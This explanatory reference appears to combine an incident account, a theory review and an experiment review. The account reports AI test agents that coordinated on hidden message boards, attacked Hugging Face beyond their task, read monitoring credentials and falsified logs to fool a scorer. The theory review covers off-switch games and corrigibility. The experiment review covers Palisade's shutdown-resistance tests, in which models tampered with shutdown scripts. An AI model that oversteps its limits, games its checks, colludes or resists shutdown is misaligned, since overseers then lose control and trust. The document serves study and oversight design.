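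The agents stayed active inside OpenAI after losing access to Hugging Face. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets. Axios noted in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that these included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI does not report that the agents used those credentials to interfere with monitoring.

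OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers partly by luck. On 20 July its responders asked Hugging Face for help with credentials they had found among the agents' files, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's server and an outside account that the agents used for storage. Before that exchange, neither company had known that the other was investigating the same agents.

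Although OpenAI could reach its own computers, it took nine days after the attribution to find every version of the research model running on them. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work using the research model's family and locked away its weights. But on 29 July, OpenAI found and shut down one more version of the model, which had been running with little traffic.

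### Why the warnings went no further

In late May, the OpenAI team that noticed the message board saw that agents were communicating and that agents were on the internet, the two things that later mattered most. OpenAI mentions no action that followed, and concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The alert on 27 June led to a proper investigation, which reached roughly the right explanation. The failure was in the decision that followed. OpenAI has said only that on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. One plausible reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so an alert that would alarm staff elsewhere may look like a sign that the test is working. Responders also had no agreed point at which an agent's behaviour required them to stop it.

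On 5 July, responders treated the problem as a damaged server. They took the server offline, repaired the flaw and rebuilt it, as a security team normally would after a break-in. But the agents still had tasks they could not complete honestly, and still tended to look for other agents that could help. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. Within two days, the agents had a new message board that worked differently.

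OpenAI's two accounts of this repair are hard to reconcile, though both may be true. In the conference talk that Axios covered, the company said it had cleared the message board by 6 July. In its later report, OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know at the time that the board existed, or why communication between agents mattered. The responders who identified the board on 27 June may never have told those leaders about it, and rebuilding the server would have removed the messages whether or not anyone senior understood them.

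OpenAI blames part of the problem on how it was organised. Misbehaving agents did not fit neatly into its categories for safety incidents or security incidents, and a proper response needed people from several specialist teams. The company is now defining which behaviour staff must escalate, who responds and who may order a stop. It had also focused its chain-of-thought monitoring on employees' coding tasks and done less in research and testing, where these agents were. It is still building a tool to let responders halt every test of a given type at once.

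### What the records revealed afterwards

Once OpenAI knew where to look, the records were informative. Wijk and colleagues had more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and chain of thought. By matching messages to the agents that wrote them, they could work out which agents had coordinated the attack and when others had joined.

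The agents' reasoning also showed that they broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they feared it would fail them for cheating. OpenAI had not switched on the check that worried them. Hugging Face and OpenAI had both described the break-in as an attempt to steal the test's answers, but the transcripts showed that agents already had a way to produce answers. Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but joined in anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon took part.

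The transcripts also provide evidence about compliance, because investigators could search them for plans to evade the people in charge. About a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not humans. OpenAI also found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. This is somewhat reassuring, but records falsified to fool a scorer can also mislead a person who relies on them.

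Wijk and colleagues found that agents had put false entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, all of them small and obvious tests of the technique. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors and graders see. The two claims conflict unless those monitors read a different record from the transcripts that OpenAI gave to METR.

METR's findings have other weaknesses. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. These assistants made mistakes and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies from the assistants but could not rule them out. They estimate they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. The dates, the number of agents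 and the general course of the attack are probably reliable, but accounts of what a particular agent was trying to do deserve more caution.

Hugging Face had much less information, since it never had the agents' reasoning. It recovered logs of about 17,600 actions from the computer that the agents had used as a base. Most of the actions had failed, and the company told Fortune (2026) that AI agents greatly increase the amount of evidence defenders have to interpret. It tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then used an open-weight model on its own servers, which finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Hugging Face learned from the logs what the attacker had done, but on 16 July it still did not know which model was responsible or who was operating it, so it could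 not have asked the operator to stop the agents.

### Whether the failure can be repaired

On one reading, the incident is alarming because these agents should have been easy to stop. OpenAI controlled the computers, no customer depended on the test, and the agents were not trying to prevent a shutdown. Three of the four conditions for a successful stop held reasonably well, but the fourth, recognition, failed several times. If a developer can overlook agents like these in its own laboratory, a government or hospital that depends on a more capable system might well do worse. Cotra, writing for herself on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and suggested that it might be the last. A proposed AI Kill Switch Act has since cited the incident.

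On a calmer reading, ordinary security work contained the agents as soon as somebody did it. Hugging Face cut the network connection, replaced credentials and rebuilt machines. In SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a security analyst argued that only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new, and that the remedies are familiar. The setting was also unusual. After the incident, OpenAI found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT product. But developers test their newest and least understood models before adding such protections, which is when a warning is most valuable.

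OpenAI was not the only developer with this problem. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also broken into real systems during testing, Axios reported. Anthropic's incidents dated back to April, and it disclosed them on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). If Anthropic found them only by reviewing old tests after OpenAI's announcement, it had missed them for months.

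The calmer reading is right about containment, but the repair of 5 July is a reason to be careful with it. That repair was also ordinary security work, and it held for only about two days because it fixed the server but did not change the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's later changes go further, with stricter isolation, training against this kind of behaviour and much wider monitoring of chains of thought. The company has since paused some training as well. OpenAI says its present monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

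Staff had more warning than that on 27 June, when they knew about the message board two weeks ahead and let the test continue. The more important fix is probably the 30-minute limit for dismissing an alert, which OpenAI introduced after this incident. Under that limit, the on-call staff would have had to justify continuing on 27 June. OpenAI now relies more heavily on chains of thought for its alerts, and these agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But GPT-6 Astra writes down less of its reasoning, so a monitor may have less to find next time.

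## The off-switch game: when a machine would let itself be stopped

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not try to prevent anyone from halting them. A more capable system might, even without a fear of death. Researchers have used small mathematical models, the best known of which is the off-switch game, to study when a system would comply with being switched off and when it would resist. The models describe idealised agents that always choose whatever best serves their preferences. Current language models fit that description loosely at best, so the results are a better guide to what designers should aim for than to how any product will behave.

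### Why most goals give a reason to keep running

In 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a machine with almost any objective would have a reason to preserve itself, because it usually cannot achieve the objective once it is off. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, put this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In a passage from his book *Human Compatible*, which Conitzer quotes in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Russell explains that a sufficiently intelligent robot whose objective is to fetch coffee will understand that it fails if somebody switches it off first, so disabling the switch becomes a step towards fetching the coffee. Russell thinks the same is true if the objective is to cure cancer or calculate the digits of pi.

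A machine can resist shutdown even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival, though some people have argued otherwise. Suppose a robot's only goal is to deliver coffee. It has a 99 percent chance of succeeding, and the only risk is that its owner switches it off. Disabling the switch raises the chance to 100 percent, so the robot will do it. Designers cannot prevent this by removing a survival instinct, because the robot never had one.

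The example depends heavily on the condition that "nothing but coffee counts". Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that a machine may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and that one goal can give it a reason to stay on while another gives it a stronger reason to allow shutdown. He adds that people who use the argument to predict a catastrophe need the stronger claim that machines would resist shutdown even when staying on would lead to catastrophe. A catastrophe would also set back many of the goals a machine might have.

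In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to show, without assuming any particular goal, that a machine is likely to resist being shut down. In their model, training settles what a machine values only in the situations it has met, and every set of values that fits the training is equally likely. The machine then faces a new situation, where it can either shut down or move to states in which it can keep collecting rewards. Most of the possible values favour staying on, provided the machine cares enough about the future. Thorstad objects that real models apply what they have learned to new cases. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never met one.

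He is right that the equal-likelihood assumption is implausible, but a machine can know a rule and still break it, as many of the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion did. Omohundro describes one reason for a machine to resist being switched off. How much that reason matters depends on what else the machine values and how reliably it acts on those values.

### The game and a worked example

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for something that would give a machine a reason to leave its off switch alone. Their machine aims only to do what is good for a particular person, but it isn't sure what that is. It moves first, and is considering an action worth *u* to her, where *u* may be positive or negative. She knows whether the action would be good for her, but the machine has only probabilities.

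| The machine's move | The human's response | Value to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once, bypassing the switch | She has no chance to respond | *u* |
| Switches itself off | She has nothing to decide | 0 |
| Proposes the action and waits | She allows it | *u* |
| Proposes the action and waits | She switches the machine off | 0 |

A machine that acts at once can expect E[*u*], the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. If it waits, a human who judges correctly will allow the action when *u* is positive and stop it when *u* is negative. The machine can then expect E[max(*u*, 0)]. The value of waiting is the difference between this and the better of the two other moves:

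E[max(*u*, 0)] − max(E[*u*], 0)

This is never negative. Whatever *u* turns out to be, max(*u*, 0) is at least as large as *u* and at least as large as 0, so its average is at least as large as what the machine gets from acting or from switching itself off. If the machine thinks *u* could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both.

Suppose *u* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off yields 0. Waiting yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human blocks the action whenever it would hurt her. The switch is therefore worth 4 to a machine that cares only about her welfare, which is the expected harm it averts, 0.4 × 10.

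The machine has a reason to wait for the human's decision only if it is uncertain about *u*. If it were sure that *u* was +10, acting and waiting would both yield 10, and any doubt about her judgement would make acting the better choice. The machine must also treat her decision as evidence about *u*. If it regarded a shutdown as a random event, waiting would yield sometimes *u* and sometimes 0, which on average is never better than choosing the larger of the two itself.

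Humans make mistakes, of course. Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting then yields 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e*, which simplifies to 6 − 10*e*. This beats the 2 from acting only while *e* is below 0.4. More generally, when acting looks better than switching off, waiting pays as long as the error rate is below

expected harm ÷ (expected harm + expected benefit)

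which here is 4 ÷ (4 + 6). A machine that is more confident its action is good expects less harm, so it will tolerate fewer human errors before it stops asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. Human error does less harm in their own model than under a constant *e*, because they assume that people err mostly when little is at stake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a machine that estimates the human's values from her messages. If she is fully rational, the machine never disables the switch. If she isn't, it has a reason to leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her values.

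Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that, beyond a certain point, making the machine more uncertain strengthens its incentive to wait but reduces the value it produces, so designers cannot simply make it as uncertain as possible. The loss is steeper when the machine has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off between a machine too certain to accept correction and one too hesitant to be useful.

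Asking also takes up the human's time, which the original game leaves out. If each question lowered the payoff by 5 in the example, waiting would yield only 1 and the machine would do better to act. *The Oversight Game* (2025) therefore studies when to use limited human oversight, instead of assuming that a person can review everything.

### What dependence does to the switch

In the original game, the human loses nothing by stopping the machine except the action she prevents. This reference adds dependence by supposing that she also loses *c* when she stops it, perhaps because her business relies on the machine and has no fallback. This extension is our own and not a published result.

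A stop is now worth −*c* instead of 0, so she presses the switch only when *u* is lower than −*c*. Waiting yields E[max(*u*, −*c*)], which in the example is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × *c* as long as *c* is no more than 10. If the machine switched itself off, she would also lose *c*, so its best alternative to waiting is still to act, which has an expected value of 2. The last column of the table applies the earlier error rate *e*. A mistaken stop is now worse, because she loses both the benefit of a good action and *c*.

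| Cost of stopping, *c* | Waiting yields | Value of the switch | Error rate below which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 4 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 22% |
| 8 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 7% |
| 10 | 2 | 0 | None |

At *c* = 10 the switch still works and the machine would still obey it, but the human has nothing to gain by pressing it. If *c* is higher, she will rationally put up with the harm. A laboratory test of whether the machine accepts shutdown would not detect this problem, which is that nobody would order the shutdown.

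The last column shows that depending on a machine can also make it less likely to let people stop it. A machine that serves its user well would wait for a person who was wrong 20 percent of the time if stopping did 4 units of damage, but would bypass the same person if stopping did 8. By its own estimate it would be right to do so, because an unnecessary shutdown does so much damage.

A human who depends on the machine still has reason to switch it off to prevent a large enough harm. If the bad outcome were −1,000 instead of −10, she would press the switch even if stopping the machine meant a loss of 10. But she has no reason to stop harms smaller than *c*, the loss from stopping. Such harms could matter a great deal if they came one after another and added up to much more than *c*. A fallback reduces *c*. Lowering it from 10 to 4 restores 2.4 of the switch's original value of 4, which is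 a rough estimate of what a fallback is worth for a single decision like this one.

The calculation assumes that the human weighs the harms correctly and that *c* is fixed. In practice an outage usually does more harm the longer it lasts. Conitzer also warns that people may be tempted to keep enjoying an AI's benefits when they should stop it. The machine in the game has no reason to encourage this, because it shares the human's interests. A machine with other aims could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, without disabling the switch.

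### Where the result weakens

The game assumes that the machine is already trying to do what is good for the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that building such a machine is a difficult open problem. Even a machine with that aim may be wrong about what could be good for her, in ways that no instruction from her can correct.

Carey (2017) constructed an example of this in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game. In CIRL, a machine learns a human's preferences while trying to satisfy them. In the example, an action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. One machine in ten has a programming error that reverses a sign, so it believes that the action is worth either 2 or 54. It is uncertain about the human's preferences,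 as a machine in the off-switch game should be, but it rates the action above the safe alternative in both cases. Ordering it to shut down changes nothing, because it can only learn from the order which of the two values applies.

The faulty machine causes a loss of 50 in 5 percent of cases, an average loss of 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2, she expects a loss no matter what orders she gives. If the designers hard-code the machine to obey a shutdown order, she can ask for the safe alternative and shut the machine down if it disobeys, for an average gain of 0.9. But this fails if the faulty machine can avoid the point at which the switch works. Carey recommends systems whose obedience depends on much weaker assumptions, such as that one small verified module works correctly. Engineers can verify small programs, as the seL4 kernel shows, but they would also have to make sure the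 machine could not bypass the module.

A perfectly rational human and a machine that shares her aims can still do best if the machine sometimes bypasses her. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, showed this with an example about deleting files. The human knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the machine knows which of the two its code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

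| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| She has the old system | +3 | −5 |
| She has the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, she cannot tell whether its code is old or new. She refuses if she has the old system, where running the code would average −1, and agrees if she has the new one, where it would average +2. The overall average is 1. They do better if the machine runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. She then knows any question concerns new code, so she answers correctly every time, and the average rises to 1.75.

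Most importantly for superintelligence, if the machine knows everything relevant that the human knows, there is a best strategy in which it never waits for her. It can always wait if she knows everything that it knows. Between these extremes, giving her more information can make the machine defer less. The machine can also always defer if it can tell her everything it has observed, but a superintelligence might know far more than it could explain or than she could absorb. Her remaining advantage would be that she knows her own wishes, and the machine would learn more about those over time.

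These examples are set up so that bypassing the human is good for her, but someone watching from outside couldn't assume that. The observer would have to distinguish a helpful machine that acts without asking because it knows better from a harmful one that also acts without asking. If machines always had to wait for the human, she would lose some of the benefit of a helpful one, but a harmful one would be much easier to recognise.

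*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) examines the assumptions about rationality. In its example, a digital assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth something between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking yields 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice yields 40.5. But her answer might be misleading, because Rob might mishear her or she might be lying or deceiving herself. If the chance of this is more than about 1.2 percent, Rob should book without asking. The formula above gives the same figure, since the expected harm from booking is 0.5 and the expected benefit is 40.5. However small the chance of a misleading answer, Rob would not defer if he were confident enough that the booking was good for Alice.

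One could reply that a machine with good reason to distrust an answer ought not to defer to it. Neth accepts that refusing to defer may be fine if Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the game was attractive because designers would not have to specify a machine's values correctly, since uncertainty would lead it to defer. If deference depends on the machine's initial beliefs about those values, designers have to get the beliefs right instead, which is probably just as hard.

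Neth also questions whether a machine would always want to learn what the human thinks. The off-switch result resembles a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, who proved in 1967 that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. The proof assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected value and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and a machine that gives extra weight to worst cases may prefer to avoid information that could mislead it. A machine that wants to hear Alice's answer could still ignore it. Neth does not estimate how often deference would fail, but he sees no good reason to think failures would be extremely rare.

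Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already identified another limitation, which is that the machine in their game can learn about the human's preferences only from her decision. If it had other sources, it might disable its switch first, consult them, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on what other information the machine can get, as well as on how accurate its confidence is. This matters for any system trained on a vast record of what people have said they want, because that record is another source of information about their preferences.

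### Corrigibility and utility indifference

The off-switch game relies on a machine's uncertainty about its goal to make it obedient. An older approach is to work out what designers would have to add to a machine whose goal is already fixed. Nate Soares and colleagues described this problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). They wanted a machine that tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, and tends to repair safety measures, such as a broken shutdown button. It should also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes, including by ensuring that any new agents it creates accept shutdown.

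The best-known proposal is utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong suggested in 2010. Suppose a machine expects 10 units of reward if it carries on and none if it shuts down. It then has a reason to prevent shutdown, but if designers offer 20 units for shutting down, it has a reason to shut itself down. Utility indifference sets the reward for shutting down equal to what the machine would expect from carrying on, in this case 10 units, so it gains nothing by causing or preventing shutdown.

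Indifference is fragile because a small advantage either way decides what the machine does. Carey shows that a machine compensated in this way will accept shutdown if avoiding the button would leave it worse off, but will avoid the button for a trivial gain, such as another use for the button's parts. If the designers refine the compensation until the machine is indifferent in every case, the theory can no longer be used to predict what it will do. An indifferent machine also has no reason to use any resources to repair a broken switch, which Soares and colleagues wanted it to do.

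Obedience alone may not be enough either. *Human Control* (2023), by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, requires a machine to shut down on request, keep the human informed enough to make the request when she should, and ensure that shutting down does no harm. These correspond closely to compliance, recognition and bearable cost. Carey and Everitt also give conditions under which a machine that learns human preferences would shut down when it should. One is that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown, which people acting on false alarms would violate.

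### Thornley's theorems and incomplete preferences

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley treats the problem as one about preferences. Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last requirement rules out the easy solution of a machine that does nothing.

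His first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, prevent people from pressing it, or press it itself. The agent's preferences are consistent in standard ways, and it cares about what happens afterwards but not about whether it interfered with the button. It will prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after a press. It can be relied on to leave the button alone only if it has no preference between the two, and a competent agent has preferences about many things.

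Another of Thornley's theorems shows that the more an agent cares about the future, the more it will give up to influence the shutdown button. A simple example uses the ingredients of a model by Saklakov, summarised in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy* (Potapov, 2026). Suppose an agent earns 1 unit a day and faces a 1 percent chance of shutdown each day. If it values each day's earnings at 90 percent of the previous day's, it would give up at most 0.8 units to remove the risk of shutdown for good. At 99 percent it would give up about 50 units, and at 99.9 percent about 909. Companies will want patient agents for long projects, and those agents would have the strongest reason to interfere with the button. In Saklakov's model, people who expect interference also have a reason to shut the machine down first, which gives it a further reason to resist.

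Thorstad accepts the first theorem but doubts that it shows much about danger. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to because the request changes the dog's preferences. A machine might similarly prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop. It would learn from the request that something may be badly wrong, and it might also care about respecting the request for its own sake. Caring about the request in this way violates Thornley's assumption that the agent doesn't care whether it interfered with the button.

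This is a good reason not to treat resistance as inevitable. But a machine will take a request as evidence that something is wrong only if it trusts the person's judgement, so Thorstad's first possibility has the weakness that Neth found in the off-switch game. The second assumes that training has made the machine reliably respect such requests, and the shutdown problem is largely about how to achieve that.

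Thornley's own solution is to give the agent incomplete preferences. Someone choosing between careers in law and music may have no preference between them, and may still have none if the law job's salary rises by £100. If she had been exactly indifferent, the extra money would have made her prefer law. Thornley wants agents to have this kind of gap in their preferences between shorter and longer runs, so that a small advantage wouldn't make them prefer either. Among runs of the same length, the agent would prefer the one in which it does its job better.

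Suppose a robot will collect 10 coins if people shut it down at noon and 20 if it runs until evening, and both are equally likely. By giving up 1 coin, it can tamper with the switch and raise its chance of running until evening to 90 percent. An ordinary agent tampers because that raises its average from 15 coins to 18. Thornley's agent compares only runs of equal length. Tampering would give it 9 coins instead of 10 if it stops at noon, and 19 instead of 20 if it runs until evening, so it leaves the switch alone. Unlike the machine in the off-switch game, it doesn't need to be uncertain about its goal or trust anyone's judgement.

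In 2026, a team led by Carissa Cullen that included Thornley reported training agents towards this pattern in small grid worlds, where an agent moves between squares to collect coins and can press a button that makes the game longer. They reduced the reward for run lengths the agent had already chosen often, which encouraged it to vary them. They measured neutrality as −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each run length. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and one that chooses the longer run 90 percent of the time scores about 0.47. The trained agents scored close to the maximum for neutrality and collected nearly as many coins as possible for the length of each run.

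Thorstad objects that this second measure misses a loss of usefulness, which he calls a safety tax. In one of his examples, a game lasts two moves unless the agent presses a button, which adds three more moves and lets it collect a second coin. An ordinary agent presses the button, but a neutral one presses it only half the time, and would do the same if the longer game offered a thousand coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning of the word.

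A robot that won't give up coins to lengthen its run can miss out on coins it would have collected later, and how much this matters depends on what counts as a longer run. The design is meant to make the robot forgo coins it could win by tampering with its off switch. But by the same reasoning, the robot would also refuse to spend a coin on recharging its battery. Its designers would have to recharge it themselves, or define the length of a run so that only an ordered shutdown shortens it. Either is easy for a coin-collecting robot but may be much harder for an agent managing a year-long project, and success in grid worlds is little evidence that either would work there.

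### Other ways to make a machine accept shutdown

Some recent proposals rank accepting correction above the machine's other goals. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) begins with an impossibility result for a simple reward-maximiser that gets no reward after shutdown, can tamper with its own reward, and has a faulty reward measure that rewards some catastrophes. His alternative ranks the machine's values in strict order, so that success at the task can never compensate for violating a higher-ranked safety value. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines a similar ranking with the ideas behind the off-switch game and Thornley's proposal.

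Conitzer considers the opposite approach, in which the machine's main goal is to be shut down. The designers would place it in a weak enclosure with a shutdown button just outside. A machine capable enough to be dangerous should be able to get out and press the button, while a less capable one would fail and do useful work instead. Conitzer acknowledges that designers would have to anticipate every dangerous capability, and that after a machine shut itself down they might build a stronger enclosure and carry on. He also describes a case in which the machine stays inside for years, people come to depend on it completely, and it then reaches the button. The safety measure itself would then cause the harm of a shutdown, at a time nobody had chosen.

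All these proposals specify what a machine should prefer, but developers of current systems cannot write preferences into a model directly. They train it on examples and rewards and then see what it does. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that this could be enough, because rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown may produce a stable disposition to accept correction. *The Veto Variable* is more pessimistic about machines that treat their goals as settled, since a possible human veto is then a disadvantage to them whatever the goal. The paper acknowledges that its conjecture holds only if trained deference fails in situations unlike those in training.

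## Tests of whether models accept shutdown

The most direct way to test whether training has made a model accept shutdown is to give it a task and order it to stop before it has finished. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, began doing this in 2025. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) report more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models. In some versions of the test, some models nearly always interfered with the shutdown mechanism. Researchers agree much more about that result than about its cause.

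### The Palisade experiment

Each model had to solve a list of simple mathematics problems, using a command to request the next one. Partway through, it received a notice that its next request would trigger a shutdown. A model that accepted shutdown would make the request and leave the list unfinished. The researchers counted a trial as resistance if the model interfered with the shutdown mechanism and answered later problems.

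The researchers deliberately left the shutdown mechanism within the model's reach. A developer would normally try to keep an off switch where the model could not touch it. The experiment therefore tests whether a model will interfere when it can, and provides little evidence about whether it could defeat a well-protected switch.

Thorstad summarises the results for the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. Without instructions about shutdown, they resisted it in 88 to 95 percent of trials. When the user told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When the user added that Grok 4 should comply even if this interrupted its task, it still resisted 67 percent of the time. Its rate fell to 2 percent only with an instruction that shutdown had priority over "literally any other instruction".

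In Palisade's first tests, in 2025, three other models, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3, never resisted shutdown, whether or not they were instructed to allow it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied when instructed to, although Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted in the larger study. Grok 3's results did not predict those of Grok 4, which did resist.

Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, which is separate from the user's messages. They do not know why. The finding is awkward because developers generally want the system prompt to carry more weight, and a company that builds a product on a model usually puts its standing orders there, so it would naturally put a shutdown instruction there too.

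The highest rate of resistance despite an explicit instruction was 97 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 96 to 98 percent. This is far above Grok 4's 72 percent, so it probably comes from a version with the instruction in the system prompt. The interval is narrow because the researchers ran that version many times. In Palisade's first experiment, o3 resisted in 79 of 100 trials, which is consistent with a true rate of about 70 to 86 percent. Neither interval covers the uncertainty about how the same model would behave with a different task or prompt wording, which is probably much larger.

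Thorstad argues that the problem lies largely with Grok 4, and that most results for the other twelve models could be evidence against widespread resistance. The argument is fair for instructions in the user's message but less convincing for those in the system prompt, where obedience fell across the models.

### The objection from Google DeepMind

In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argued that Palisade had given the models conflicting instructions, because the user asked the model to answer every problem and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from doing so. They rebuilt the experiment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of several versions.

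| What the user told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| Allow shutdown if a notice arrives | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before everything else, and this is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Nothing about shutdown until the problems are finished, then shut down | 100% |

The first two figures overstate resistance compared with Palisade's, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. A model that tried to hand in its answers early, or looked around before complying, would fail their test but not Palisade's. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied every time, over 500 runs each, when the researchers used the clearer instructions or waited until the task was finished.

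Gemini's chain of thought supported their explanation. In 89 percent of the cases where Gemini failed to comply despite an advance warning, it raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. A critic objected that the original instructions weren't very ambiguous, and that few pupils would hide their pens if a teacher setting a maths quiz said that somebody might come to take them and that the pupils should let him. A co-author answered that an escape room was a closer comparison. If a voice announced that taking the key would end the game early, a player might well assume that the real puzzle was how to take the key anyway.

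The successful prompt both ranked the orders and explained how to comply. Some earlier failures had occurred because Gemini treated doing nothing as the proper response to a shutdown notice, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from ranking the orders. Thorstad also concludes that giving a model the reason for a shutdown removes its resistance. But compliance was already at 100 percent before the researchers mentioned a replacement, so their result cannot show that the reason helped.

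Commenters on Palisade's first results had already raised a similar objection, and Palisade had tested a series of clearer prompts. It published the results while Rajamanoharan and Nanda were preparing their post. OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47 percent of trials after the user had told it to allow shutdown even if the task was incomplete. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's prompts in their version of the experiment and confirmed that these prompts worked less well than their own. They took this as further evidence that behaviour in the experiment depends heavily on wording.

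Palisade's researchers accept much of this. They say they never attributed the behaviour to a general wish to survive, and that a drive to complete the task explains a good deal of it. But they point out that anyone who tries enough prompts can find one that removes almost any particular behaviour. They came across the resistance in roughly the second set-up they tried, whereas Rajamanoharan and Nanda adjusted their instructions after studying how Gemini failed. People who need to stop a system in an emergency may not have had the chance to find the right wording in advance.

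### Three possible causes

A model might resist shutdown because training rewarded it so heavily for finishing tasks that it treats shutdown as another obstacle. It might be trying to obey but have misjudged which instruction its user cares about more. Or it might prefer to keep running, even when it has nothing left to do. Each cause, if strong and acting alone, would produce a different pattern of behavior.

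| Cause | Stopped mid-task, priority unclear | Stopped mid-task, shutdown clearly first | Stopped after finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to complete the task | Resists | Resists | Complies |
| Ambiguous instructions | May resist | Complies | Complies |
| Preference to continue | Resists | Resists | Resists |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini match the pattern for ambiguous instructions in the Google DeepMind experiment. Grok 4 doesn't, because it usually resisted even when the user had said that shutdown mattered more than the unfinished task. Ordering Grok 4 to shut down after it had finished its task would help show whether it resisted in order to complete the task or to keep running. Researchers could also interrupt a model but promise it that a second copy would finish the task. A model that was only trying to complete the task would then have little reason to resist.

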